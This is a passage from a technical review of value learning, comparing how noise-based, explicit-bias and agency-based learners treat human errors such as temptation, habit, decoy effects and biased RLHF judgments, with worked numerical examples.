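| Network, assumed optimal | 67.0 | 87.3 | 86.4 | 52.8 |
| Network, assumed Boltzmann | 79.7 | 73.9 | 74.4 | 77.3 |
| Network, learned with some known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.1 | 98.5 |
| Network, learned from a near-optimal start | 86.4 | 88.5 | 87.5 | 75.8 |
| Conventional planner, assumed near-optimal | 71.9 | 98.1 | 96.1 | 47.7 |

Learning the error model worked better on average than assuming one. However, the conventional planner beat both learned models for all six kinds of people whose behaviour had no noise, although its assumption was wrong for five of them. It did badly overall because it failed on noisy behaviour. Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the biases was much smaller than the loss from approximating planning with a network.

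The scoring was also lenient, because a machine could get close to the best possible score by going to the best square and staying there. A learner that identified this square could therefore score well even if it got much of the rest wrong.

Joint training needed the near-optimal start and recovered only 2.6 percent of the reward without it. For unbiased people without noise, however, the version without that start predicted 72 percent of their moves when the walls changed, compared with 64 percent for the version with it. The conventional planner recovered 98 percent of the reward but predicted only 26 percent of the moves, partly because several moves are often equally good. Choosing an error model by predictive accuracy would therefore have meant choosing the one that was worst at inferring values.

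Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed. They recommend a middle ground between learning from data and using known human biases, at least until differentiable planners improve. They did not test the method on real people.

### Learning values directly from behavior

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network on examples of behavior with known rewards to predict rewards directly from behavior, without learning a planner. On the mazes from the 2019 study, this method recovered nearly all the reward for every kind of biased person. This suggests that much of the earlier difficulty came from learning a planner and inverting it to infer rewards.

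The method also works when people don't really attempt the task. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the demonstrations were only gestures toward the goal. A robot trained on the inferred reward closed 82 percent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 percent for one trained on the true reward.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a suitable network, the method finds the average of the rewards that could explain the observed behavior, weighted by their probability. If half the people in the training data who bought doughnuts near a shop had given in to temptation and half liked doughnuts best, the method would return an average of the two groups' values, and more examples of the same behavior would not separate them.

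The people the learned error model is used on must also make the same kinds of errors as the people in the training data. The main experiments used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations with known rewards. A researcher could collect such data from a game with assigned goals, but people may make different errors in a game than they do elsewhere, which is also a problem when fitting β.

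### The Boltzmann policy distribution

A learner can also account for recurring errors without first collecting behavior for which the rewards are known. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) starts with the example of a person who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the shortest, but the person takes route A four days in a row. A Boltzmann learner that is given the person's preference for a short walk still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each earlier choice as an independent error.

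Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply the Boltzmann formula to whole policies:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

Here J(π) is the expected total discounted reward from following policy π. Good policies are more probable than bad ones, but a person who has a slightly bad policy keeps following it. After each action, the learner uses Bayes' rule to update each policy's probability, then averages the policies' predictions for the next action.

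The formula also needs a starting distribution over policies, one that does not yet account for rewards. Laidlaw and Dragan choose one in which most policies nearly always take the same action in the same situation. This makes past behavior informative, since someone who followed a highly random policy would be hard to predict even if the learner knew the policy.

Suppose a learner knows that someone values salad more than doughnuts. If it assumes independent noise, it might assign a probability of 0.12 to the person buying a doughnut on each visit to the shop, regardless of earlier choices. In a simplified policy model, 12 percent of such people habitually buy a doughnut at the shop, the rest habitually have salad, and everyone breaks their habit one time in 20. The probability of a doughnut is then 0.16 on the first visit. If the person buys a doughnut on each of the first two visits, the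 probability rises to 0.93 on the third.

There are far too many possible policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network to generate them. The network takes the current situation and 1,000 random numbers that stay fixed throughout a game, and each set of numbers gives a different policy. Training rewards the network for producing policies that are successful and varied, and requires the rules and goal of the game but no human data.

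The policy model was tested on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens tested, the Boltzmann model predicted people's actions no better than chance. The policy model adapted to each player within a game of about three minutes and predicted their actions nearly as well as a program trained to imitate other people's games.

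That comparison makes the Boltzmann model look worse than it was. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", which does nothing, so a model could score well just by predicting it. When Laidlaw and Dragan left these actions out, the Boltzmann model improved but still did worse than the other two.

They also trained artificial teammates using each model and paired them with a program that imitated human players. The teammates trained on the policy model did better than those trained on the Boltzmann model. Letting the teammates remember their partner's earlier actions made little difference, so practice with varied partners may have helped more than adapting to a particular one.

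### Between noise and named biases

With the Boltzmann policy distribution, as with the noise treatment, a researcher doesn't have to list particular biases. Errors can still recur, as in the explicit treatment, and the learner can discover them. But the model doesn't explain why they happen. The person who takes route A might do so out of habit, because of a false belief about the distance or through poor planning, and the model gives an assistant no way to decide whether to show them a map or leave them alone.

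*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) departs less from uniform noise by letting β depend on the situation, but one mistake, such as eating a doughnut, still doesn't help predict the next.

In Laidlaw and Dragan's experiments, the learner already knew the reward. They expect a better model of behavior to improve reward inference, but leave this to later work. A small calculation shows what could change. Suppose a learner thinks someone is equally likely to prefer salad or doughnuts, and that the person chooses the less preferred lunch with probability 0.12 either way. If these errors are independent, each doughnut lunch favors a preference for doughnuts by about seven to one, so after 73 such lunches the learner is practically certain that the person prefers doughnuts.

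If the 12 percent are instead people with a fixed habit, the first doughnut still favors a liking for doughnuts by seven to one, but later ones add no evidence, because the person would buy a doughnut every time under either explanation. After a year of doughnuts, the learner would still assign a 12 percent chance that the person values salad more. This avoids the Boltzmann learner's false certainty, but it also means that repeated purchases cannot confirm a real liking.

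This example depends heavily on the 12 percent figure. In the actual formula, the probability of a habit falls exponentially with its total expected harm, so a lifelong habit that does someone great harm would look very unlikely to be a mistake.

### Tasks with a known goal

If a person's goal is known, a learner can treat departures from it as errors. Reddy and colleagues used tasks with known goals to learn what people believed about a game's controls, and Ghosal and colleagues used them to fit β. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* uses the same idea to estimate biases in attention. Its simulated drivers plan using only some of the objects on the road. They favor objects that matter for the plan, but they also have learned tendencies, such as ignoring ice. In realistic traffic scenes, 12 minutes of driving with a known goal was enough to estimate similar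 tendencies.

The researchers then tried to model a driver who overlooked ice as one who saw everything and liked driving on ice. They fitted a bonus for visiting ice, along with the noise level and discount factor, but could not reproduce the behavior. The original driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the fitted driver mostly crossed the first and sometimes failed to reach its destination. A mistake can therefore produce behavior that a simple preference doesn't explain, although a more flexible reward function might still have fitted this driver.

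Questions with a known correct answer can serve the same purpose for people. When people value lotteries, they tend to give too much weight to small chances, and to losses compared with gains. Economists often treat these patterns as preferences about risk. In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) asked people to value lotteries and riskless "mirrors" of them. The mirror of a 10 percent chance of $25 is 10 percent of $25 for certain, which is worth $2.50 whatever someone thinks about risk. The same patterns appeared in the mirrors, often just as strongly, so Oprea attributed much of the behavior to mistakes in handling complexity.

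The finding is in dispute. Banki and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* and found that the result came mainly from the 75 percent of participants who made errors on comprehension questions. According to the revised comment, participants who probably understood the task valued the mirrors correctly but still showed the usual patterns with lotteries. *New Comment on Oprea (2024)* reports that 55 percent of participants valued 90 boxes of $25 less than 10 boxes of $25. Oprea contests the reanalysis in *Oprea response to Banki et al*. If the critics are right, participants did make mistakes in valuing the mirrors, but the experiment caused those mistakes.

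### Response times

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard account in psychology, a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until the evidence for one reaches a threshold. Let v be the strength of the preference and a the threshold. In the simplest version, with a standard amount of noise,

odds of choosing the preferred option = exp(2av)

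average decision time = (a/v) tanh(av)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. Choices alone reveal only the product av, just as the lunches revealed only the product of β and the value gap. Decision times allow a learner to separate the two. Suppose Ann and Bob both choose salad 80 percent of the time, but Bob takes four times as long. Under the model, his preference is half as strong as Ann's and his threshold is twice as high, so he cares less about the difference but decides more carefully.

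*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) finds that response times add the most information when preferences are strong. If someone always chooses salad, only the speed of their choices shows how much they prefer it. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) develops a method for using response times in which small errors in the response-time model do not bias the inferred reward.

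Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, study a network that must infer a new person's preferences from examples, without retraining. They prove that when a simplified one-layer network is given only choices, its predictions for some people remain wrong even with unlimited examples, and that adding response times can remove this error. An ordinary Boltzmann fit with a known β can recover the value gaps from enough varied choices, although the paper describes the task as impossible from choices alone.

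None of this shows whether a strong preference is a mistake. A person might buy a doughnut quickly because they love doughnuts, because the smell is hard to resist, or out of habit. They might hesitate between two lunches because they feel conflicted, or because they like both about equally.

### Regret and correction

Regret might help distinguish lapses from deliberate treats when speed does not. Suppose people regret 70 percent of their lapses and 20 percent of their deliberate treats. One regretted doughnut then favors a lapse by 3.5 to one, and two favor it by about 12 to one if the regrets are independent. But researchers can estimate these percentages only from cases where they already know which doughnuts were lapses. They also need an error model for regret itself, because someone may feel guilty about a treat they would choose again after careful thought.

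Another approach is to correct a possible mistake and see whether the person's behavior changes, as with the sign on the closed noodle shop. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) does something similar for things people overlook. Someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee might carefully keep it away from a laptop but give little attention to how close it comes to a person. A standard learner could conclude that the teacher doesn't care about that distance.

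The robot in this study first looks for features that the person handled inconsistently in the demonstrations, and uses a language model to set aside those that are probably irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple. It treats the remaining features as neglected and discards what it had inferred about them. It then asks the person to compare movements that differ in those features, and tells them what to focus on. In simulations, discarding the unreliable inferences improved results by up to 30.8 percent over a standard method when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with people, discarding these inferences and telling people what to focus on each significantly improved the inferred reward, and the two worked better together.

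Drawing people's attention to something can also make them give it more importance than they otherwise would. Merker and colleagues' learner assumes that people who receive an explanation judge only the features it mentions. This assumption is reasonable for finding out whether someone wants hot coffee kept away from people. It would be less useful for the ten lunches, because a person told to think only about health would choose the salad even if they would gladly trade a little health for an occasional doughnut.

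## Biased judgments in training language models on human preferences

Like the robot that Merker and colleagues taught, a language model can learn from people's comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A *reward model* learns from many of these choices to score answers, and further training makes the language model more likely to give answers that score well.

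As Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues explain in *KTO* (2024), the usual error model for these choices is the Bradley–Terry model, the Boltzmann formula for two options:

P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is the score of an answer, and training adjusts the scores to make the judges' choices as probable as possible. Horter, Markham and colleagues note in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) that researchers typically use one fixed β for every judge and every comparison. This assumes that judges are equally reliable on all questions and that their errors are random.

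### How a bias becomes a reward

Suppose the person with the ten lunches asks a chatbot whether doughnuts are a healthy lunch. One answer is short and accurate, and the other is long and wrong. The judges value accuracy, and on reflection would put an accurate answer 1 unit ahead of a wrong one. But length impresses them, and a long answer gets an extra 1.5 units when they choose. At β = 1, they choose as follows:

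| Comparison | Judges' choice | Gap the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate or wrong, same length | Accurate, 73% | 1 for accurate |
| Long or short, equally accurate | Long, 82% | 1.5 for long |
| Short and accurate, or long and wrong | Long and wrong, 62% | 0.5 for long and wrong |

Judges who really valued length would make the same choices as judges who were only biased toward it, so the reward model would learn the same scores from both. More comparisons would only make those scores more precise, and a different β for all comparisons would only rescale them. A bias toward confident answers, or toward answers that agree with the judge, would affect the scores in the same way.

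Training then enlarges the effect. RLHF usually maximizes the average score minus a penalty for departing from the language model's original behavior. If w is the weight on the penalty, the best policy has the same form as Ortega and Braun's formula, with the original model supplying the default probabilities:

new odds = original odds × exp(score gap / w)

Suppose the original model gives the long, wrong answer one time in ten and the short, accurate one otherwise, and w is 0.1. The gap of 0.5 then multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by e⁵, or about 148. The trained model therefore gives the wrong answer 94 percent of the time, although only 62 percent of the judges' choices favored it.

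A researcher who suspected this bias could write it into the model by fitting separate terms for accuracy and length, then dropping the length term before training. In the example, the accurate answer would then correctly lead by 1 unit. This works only if the comparisons include long and short answers of equal accuracy, or provide some other way to separate the effects of accuracy and length. The researcher also has to decide that length itself has no value, although some long answers are better because they are more complete.

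### A separate β for each comparison

Horter and colleagues instead keep the Bradley–Terry formula and lower β for comparisons that look biased. A language model acts as a detector. It reads the question, the two answers and the judge's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The comparison then gets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k (θ − D)))

where θ is the threshold at which β falls to a half and k sets how sharply it falls. In their larger experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. A choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.998, while one with D = 0.6 gets 0.002, so the formula works almost like a switch. A choice with a β close to zero hardly affects the scores.

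For example, suppose three of four judges make the biased choice. With β fixed at 1, the biased answer leads by ln 3, or 1.1 units. If the detector assigns 0.6 to the three biased choices and 0.2 to the fourth, the best-fitting scores put the correct answer ahead by 5.6 units.

Horter and colleagues tested this on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The smaller set has 205 questions about eight biases: anchoring, neglect of base rates, the conjunction fallacy, the gambler's fallacy, insensitivity to sample size, overconfidence, the regression fallacy and sunk costs. An example of the conjunction fallacy is thinking that someone is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The larger set covers 29 biases in about 29,000 cases. For each question, the researchers paired the correct answer with one that a biased person would give. They simulated the judges by marking the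 biased answer as preferred in a chosen share of comparisons.

These are the percentages of correct answers on the larger set after training. The model gave 42.4 percent before any training.

| Biased choices per correct choice | β fixed at 1 | Separate β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 67.6 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 53.5 |

When a quarter of the simulated judgments were correct and the rest were biased, the model trained with a fixed β was correct less than 2 percent of the time. Training had enlarged the bias, as in the doughnut example. Fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did no better, and neither did random values. On the smaller set, the model trained with the separate β answered 49.2 percent of questions correctly, compared with 9 to 10 percent for the other settings. Its score was 8.3 points higher than the untrained model's, but the difference could be chance because the test had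 only 21 questions. Training on the larger set did not significantly change the model's accuracy on a separate test of truthfulness.

### What lowering β cannot correct

Setting β to zero for a biased choice removes it from the evidence but doesn't reverse it, so the correct preference has to come from judges who avoided the bias. If every judge preferred long answers and the detector flagged every such choice, the reward model would have no data to train on.

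β must also depend on what the judge chose. When Horter and colleagues made it depend only on whether the question was likely to provoke a bias, 9.4 percent of answers on the smaller set were correct, no better than with a fixed β. Lowering β for a whole question reduces the weight of good and bad judgments equally, so the biased majority still outweighs the rest. Giving a person a lower β near the doughnut shop has the same problem.

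But a β that depends on the choice no longer describes how a judge chooses. If the correct answer leads by 2 units in the example above, the formula gives the correct choice a probability of 0.88 and the biased one 0.50, which add up to more than 1. The method is better understood as a way of weighting evidence, which is also how Horter and colleagues describe it. The detector's output determines which evidence gets more weight.

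The results depended heavily on how well the detector recognized each bias. For the 21 biases it recognized more than 85 percent of the time, the separate β raised accuracy by over 80 points compared with a fixed one. For the four biases where it was close to guessing, the gain was at most one point. On the larger set, the researchers also used 20 labeled examples of each bias to find the types where the detector's ratings ran in the wrong direction, and reversed those ratings. These labels, about 580 in total, supply the normative assumptions that Armstrong hoped could come from a few labeled cases. In the example of the ten lunches, someone would have to label the doughnuts as lapses before the method could discount them.

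Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, but say they do so only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This is a good defense for probability puzzles, which have right answers, but a weaker one for tastes. The paper's trained models also only had to answer A or B, so its experiments don't show how the method would handle a judge's preference for long or flattering prose.

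### KTO and prospect theory

KTO, short for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, includes a specific account of human bias in the training objective. The account is prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome z as a gain or loss from a reference point z₀. With the typical values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated from choices about money, the perceived value is

v(z) = (z − z₀)^0.88 for gains

v(z) = −2.25 (z₀ − z)^0.88 for losses

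A coin flip that wins $100 or loses $50 gains $25 on average, but a person whose perceived value is 57.5 for the win and −70.4 for the loss will refuse it. A learner that treated loss aversion as an error could infer that the person wants money and take the bet for them, while one that treated perceived value as the person's real value would refuse on their behalf.

KTO resembles the second learner, since it trains the language model to maximize perceived value. Judges mark single answers as desirable or undesirable instead of comparing two. An answer's reward r is the logarithm of how many times more probable training has made it, and the reference point z₀ is the average of r over the answers the model now gives. With σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), an S-shaped curve, the perceived value is

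v = λ_D σ(b (r − z₀)) for a desirable answer

v = λ_U σ(b (z₀ − r)) for an undesirable answer

The number b sets how quickly the value levels off, and the two λs set how much each kind of answer counts.

How much human bias this method adopts is less clear than its name suggests. Ethayarajh and colleagues set both λs to 1 by default, which leaves out loss aversion. When the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples differ, they recommend giving the desirable ones between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable ones, because this worked best on most tests. A loss-averse person would instead give the undesirable ones more weight. They also write that a value function for monetary gambles almost certainly differs from how people judge text.

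The curve still helps with training. One model scored 13.5 points higher on school mathematics problems when trained with KTO instead of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method that learns directly from comparisons. Straightening the curve cut the model's score on a set of reasoning problems from 52.6 to 6.1 percent. These tests measure skill at problems with known answers, so they don't show that KTO infers people's values more accurately.

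One explanation for the improvement is that the curve is nearly flat at both ends, so examples with extreme rewards barely affect training. Some of those examples are mislabeled, and giving them little weight protects the model from random errors, but not from a bias that most judges share. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when judges disagree about two answers, KTO with equal λs makes the majority's choice relatively more likely, so if most judges prefer the long, wrong answer about doughnuts, KTO will favor it too.

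### Language models as observers of people

Horter and colleagues' detector is a language model that judges people's choices, so its assumptions about human error matter. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, tested such assumptions in models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.

In one task, the models predicted which of two gambles people would choose in 9,831 problems with recorded human choices. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always choosing the gamble with the higher average payoff, while people's choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people did.

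In the other task, value inference, the models saw 47 choices between groups of candies and ranked them by how strongly each choice suggested a liking for a particular candy. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking. It also closely matched the results of inverting a Boltzmann model with Bayes' rule. People expect others to be more rational than they really are, and the human judgments that Evans and colleagues used to test their model of temptation may contain the same mistake.

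Studies from 2025 found the same tendency in other settings. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in a game where players pick a number from 0 to 100 and try to come closest to a fraction of the average, such as two-thirds. If the others average 50, the best choice is about 33, but perfect reasoners who expect everyone else to reason perfectly all choose 0. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that the models often lost because they expected their human opponents to reason more than they did. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*.

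*Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025), a case study on changing health habits, found that language models predicted people's behavior about as well as human raters did, and that both sets of predictions differed from what people did. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found that simulated participants in business experiments showed human biases, such as overreacting to recent changes in stable conditions, but on average came closer to the best decisions than real participants did.

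A language model can also infer too much from a choice. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), researchers told GPT-4o that people had chosen 28 units of one unfamiliar currency over 26 of another. In every response, it concluded that people preferred the first currency. The choice is weak evidence of that at best, because someone who valued the two currencies equally would also take the larger amount.

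Most of the 2026 research concerns how language models choose, which matters when they replace human judges. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that older models usually calculated the average payoff correctly, but details of the scenario still influenced their choices, while newer models followed the calculation more consistently. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs.

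Newer models still respond to framing. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave 12 models, including GPT 5.4, choices between a standard and a premium product. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the context suggested pleasure, such as a treat, as when it suggested a practical purchase. People shift in the same direction, according to a leading theory because they care more about quality and less about price. The researchers found both changes in only 26 percent of the combinations of model and context they analyzed. An error model designed for human judges may therefore fit a language model poorly even when the language model's choices resemble people's.

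None of this shows what current models assume about people, since a model that maximizes average payoffs in its own choices could still predict that people won't. No one appears to have published a repeat of Liu and colleagues' inference task on the models of 2026. Horter and colleagues' stronger detector, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, identified the more biased answer in 98 percent of pairs in the smaller set. But those were textbook biases, which the researchers expect language models learned to recognize from their training text. Bias is harder to detect when a judge picks a longer answer without noticing why.

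## Which errors each treatment mistakes for values

The three treatments differ on errors that follow a pattern, but none has much trouble with random slips. Skalse and Abate proved that a noise learner ranks the best option first as long as the person chooses it most often. Explicit error models nearly always include some noise too. An agency measure could count slips as part of the goal only by listing the days they happened, and for the ten lunches that list took more bits than it saved.

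### Temptation, false beliefs and short look-ahead

Alexander Peysakhovich, in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, tests a noise learner and an explicit one on temptation. The simulated person has two reward functions. The one for fast, automatic decisions, r₁, gives 1 to a doughnut and 0 to a kale smoothie. The one for deliberate decisions, r₂, takes account of a diet and gives −1 to the doughnut and 1 to the smoothie. The person picks the action a that maximizes

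r₂(a) − ψ (r₁(a*) − r₁(a))

where a* is the best action according to r₁ and ψ is the cost of self-control. The doughnut scores −1 and the smoothie 1 − ψ, so the person eats the doughnut if ψ is above 2. Automatic decisions also discount the future more steeply, by 0.6 per step instead of 0.99. Choosing t steps ahead therefore raises the limit on ψ to 2 × (0.99/0.6)^t. At ψ = 5, the value in the simulations, the person eats the doughnut on the spot but commits to the smoothie if they choose two steps ahead.

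These people walked around a doughnut to reach a smoothie, but ate the doughnut if they started close to it. A learner that assumed noisy rational choice inferred that they liked doughnuts, because it had no other way to explain why they ate them. Learners with the right two-part model found that only r₁ favored doughnuts. Peysakhovich can call the doughnuts errors only by also assuming that r₂ holds the person's true values. An agency measure has no term for self-control and, by definition, counts the doughnuts as a value if "near the shop" takes few enough bits to describe.

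A lasting false belief also misleads a learner that treats errors as noise, as it did in the grid experiment by Reddy and colleagues. A learner with an explicit error model can separate beliefs from values if it knows the facts and has seen the person pursue some known goals. Kosoy's score g can detect a false belief that is simple to describe, but g₀ can't.

When someone doesn't look far ahead, a learner that treats errors as noise overestimates how much they value whatever is close. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, even a rough model of short-sightedness usually avoided most of the damage. An agency measure may infer too narrow a goal, because a short-sighted person resembles MacDermott and colleagues' policy that always went to the nearest target.

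### Habit

Someone acts from habit when they repeat a familiar response without weighing its outcome. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, suggest modeling this as a mixture. With probability ν the person follows a default policy π₀, and otherwise they choose by the Boltzmann formula:

P(a | s) = ν π₀(a | s) + (1 − ν) exp(β V(a)) / Σ_b exp(β V(b))

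The model is meant to help a machine predict what people would do under many possible goals, but a learner could also use it to infer people's goals from what they do.

Suppose a person prefers salad by 2 units, but the default at the shop is to buy a doughnut, and they follow this habit with probability ν = 0.9. With β = 1, they buy a doughnut 91 percent of the time, and a Boltzmann learner infers that they prefer doughnuts by 2.3 units. Adding ν to the model isn't enough to identify their preference, because someone with no habit who prefers doughnuts by 2.3 units would buy just as many, and so would someone who is indifferent and acts from habit 82 percent of the time.

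Psychologists commonly use outcome devaluation, which *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) describes as a test of sensitivity to an outcome's current value. They make the outcome less attractive and see whether the behavior changes. Suppose each person has eaten doughnuts all morning, which lowers the value of another one by 5 units. The doughnut lover then buys one 7 percent of the time, while the person with the habit still buys one 90 percent of the time. The learner can infer ν from the purchases that remain, then work out the preference from the original 91 percent. The result is sensitive to small errors in ν because only one choice in ten involves deliberation. If the learner puts ν at 0.91 instead of 0.90, the preference for salad comes out as 3.8 units instead of 2.

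The test also depends on how habit and deliberation combine. According to *Habits and goals in synergy* (2023), most studies that include both add them together, as in the mixture, but its own model uses habit as a starting distribution that the goal revises. Ortega and Braun's formula similarly multiplies the default probabilities by exp(βV). *Exploiting Hierarchy for Learning and Transfer in KL-regularized RL* (2019), which trains artificial agents with a formula of this type, notes that the term for the "default or habitual policy" can act like an extra reward. If people work this way, devaluing doughnuts by 5 units divides everyone's odds of buying one by the same factor of 148, and the test no longer distinguishes habit from taste. Time pressure would be a better test, because only the habit is left as β falls toward zero.

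An explicit learner can therefore recognize a habit if it has the right model and the right experiment. With an agency measure, devaluation may even make a habit look more like a goal. "A doughnut at the shop, full or not" is a shorter description than a taste for doughnuts that fades as the person fills up, so the behavior that psychologists treat as a sign of habit makes the corresponding goal simpler to describe. This argument rests on the definition of the measure, but for the noise treatment there is also experimental evidence. In Cundy and Filan's simulation, a taxi driver followed familiar routines, and a learner whose model left out routines became more certain of the wrong rewards with every trip.

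### Decoys

A context effect is a change in someone's choice caused by the other options on offer. The best known is the attraction effect, or decoy effect, in which, for example, stale doughnuts make a fresh one more popular. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes the standard test, in which some people choose between two comparable products and others see the same two plus a decoy that is worse in every respect than only one of them. *Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that experiments have found the effect with cars, microwave ovens, beer and apartments. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) lists decoys among the influences that can bias human feedback.

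Suppose people choose salad 60 percent of the time and a fresh doughnut 40 percent, the starting values in an example from *Tossing Quantum Coins and Dice* (2021). When a café adds stale doughnuts to this menu, the shares become 43 percent salad, 55 percent fresh doughnut and 2 percent stale. No Boltzmann model can fit both menus, because adding an option enlarges the sum in the formula and so lowers every other option's share, whereas here the fresh doughnut's share rises. At β = 1, a learner given only choices from the short menu infers that salad is worth 0.41 units more than the fresh doughnut, and one given only choices from the long menu infers that the fresh doughnut is worth 0.25 more. A learner given both equally often infers that salad is worth 0.08 more. It would rank the fresh doughnut higher if the stale doughnuts were out on more than five days in eight, so the inferred values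 depend on how often the café offers them.

Explicit models give the menu its own terms. *DeepHalo* (2026) uses a decomposition in which the utility of option j on a menu S is

u_j(S) = v_j(∅) + Σ_k v_j({k}) + …

Here v_j(∅) is the option's intrinsic utility, v_j({k}) is the effect of having option k on the menu, and later terms are the effects of combinations of options. A decoy effect is a positive v_j({k}). In the example, the stale doughnuts improve the fresh doughnut's position relative to salad by 0.65 units.

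Subtracting that effect isn't enough to identify the intrinsic values, because a choice always involves at least two options. The 0.41-unit lead for salad already includes any effect that the salad and the fresh doughnut have on each other. Calling that lead the true preference assumes that the two-item menu is neutral, which the choices don't show. The shift also may not be an error, since it could be an unsure customer's sensible response to the menu.

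*Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019) extends the Boltzmann model so that a learner can estimate context effects without being given a list of them. *Pacos* (2023) uses three named factors and predicts preference reversals in data from real users. Both models help find context effects, but their predictions don't show which menu reveals what people value.

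An agency measure would count a dependable decoy effect as a value, because a short goal can describe it. One such goal is "salad, unless there are stale doughnuts". If decoys sway someone in every kind of shop, the short goal "have something that beats another thing on offer" covers all the cases.

### Conflict between parts of a person

In *Value Learning for Irrational Toy Models* (2017), Patrick LaVictoire, posting as orthonormal, proposed a simple agent for testing value learners. The agent has three rankings of the possible outcomes. If at least two rankings put one option above all the others available, it takes that option. Otherwise it picks at random.

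Here is a version with lunches, each ranking running from best to worst:

- health: salad, soup, doughnut, spoiled soup
- taste: doughnut, salad, soup, spoiled soup
- fullness: soup, doughnut, salad, spoiled soup

When the agent chooses between two lunches at a time, it takes salad over soup, soup over a doughnut, and a doughnut over salad. These preferences are circular, so no ranking can reproduce them. When it chooses among all four lunches, it takes none of them more than half the time, and it takes the spoiled soup a quarter of the time.

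LaVictoire suggests a minimal demand on a learner. If all three rankings put one outcome above another, the learner should not bring about the worse one when it could have brought about the better. A Boltzmann learner can fail even this. Suppose the canteen offers all four lunches on half the days, and only soup and a doughnut on the rest. The agent takes soup on every two-item day and picks at random on the others. Let the relative weights exp(βV) be 1 for salad, 1 for spoiled soup, s for soup and d for the doughnut. The best fit makes the expected number of each lunch equal to the observed number. For spoiled soup and doughnuts, this gives

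1 / (2 + s + d) = 1/4

d / (2 + s + d) + d / (s + d) = 1/4

The first equation gives s + d = 2, and the second then gives d = 1/3. At β = 1 the learner values spoiled soup 1.1 units more than a doughnut, because the agent always chose soup over the doughnut but never had to choose between soup and spoiled soup. An assistant choosing between spoiled soup and a doughnut would therefore serve the spoiled soup. Data from days when the agent chose directly between those two would correct this.

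An explicit learner that modeled the voting rule would do better. There are 216 ways to assign rankings of salad, soup and doughnut to three voters, and only 12 produce circular choices, six for each direction of the circle. Those six differ only in which voter has which ranking, so the learner could infer all three rankings from the direction of the circle. By contrast, each consistent order of the lunches fits 34 assignments. But the learner still couldn't determine what to serve from the full menu, because for each of the three good lunches, two of the three rankings favor the same alternative over it.

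Kosoy's utility functions apply to whole histories, which include the menus, so "salad over soup, soup over doughnut, doughnut over salad" is an allowed goal and a short one. Her measure could therefore count these circular preferences as what the agent wants. If utility depends only on the food, MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives the circular choices a score of zero when the three pairs are equally common. Kosoy's suggestion that several selves may cooperate and act as one doesn't fit this agent, because its rankings only produce votes. LaVictoire adds that a human brain is more complicated than this agent.

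### The errors compared

In this table, "value" means that the learner counts the error as something the person wants.

| Error | Noise | Explicit | Agency | What the verdicts rest on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Error, if the best option is still the most frequent | Error, if the model includes noise | Error, unless the slips are cheap to list | Theorem for noise, toy calculation for agency |
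| Temptation | Value, if the person usually gives in | Error, if the model includes it and says which self counts | Value, if the circumstance is cheap to describe | Simulations for noise and explicit, definition for agency |
| False belief | Value, if it lasts | Error, if the learner knows the facts and some of the goals | Error under g if the belief is cheap to describe, never a false belief under g₀ | Experiments for noise and explicit, definition for agency |
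| Short look-ahead | Too much value on what is near | Error, even if the model of it is only roughly right | Lack of skill, or too narrow a goal | Simulations for noise and explicit, reasoning for agency |
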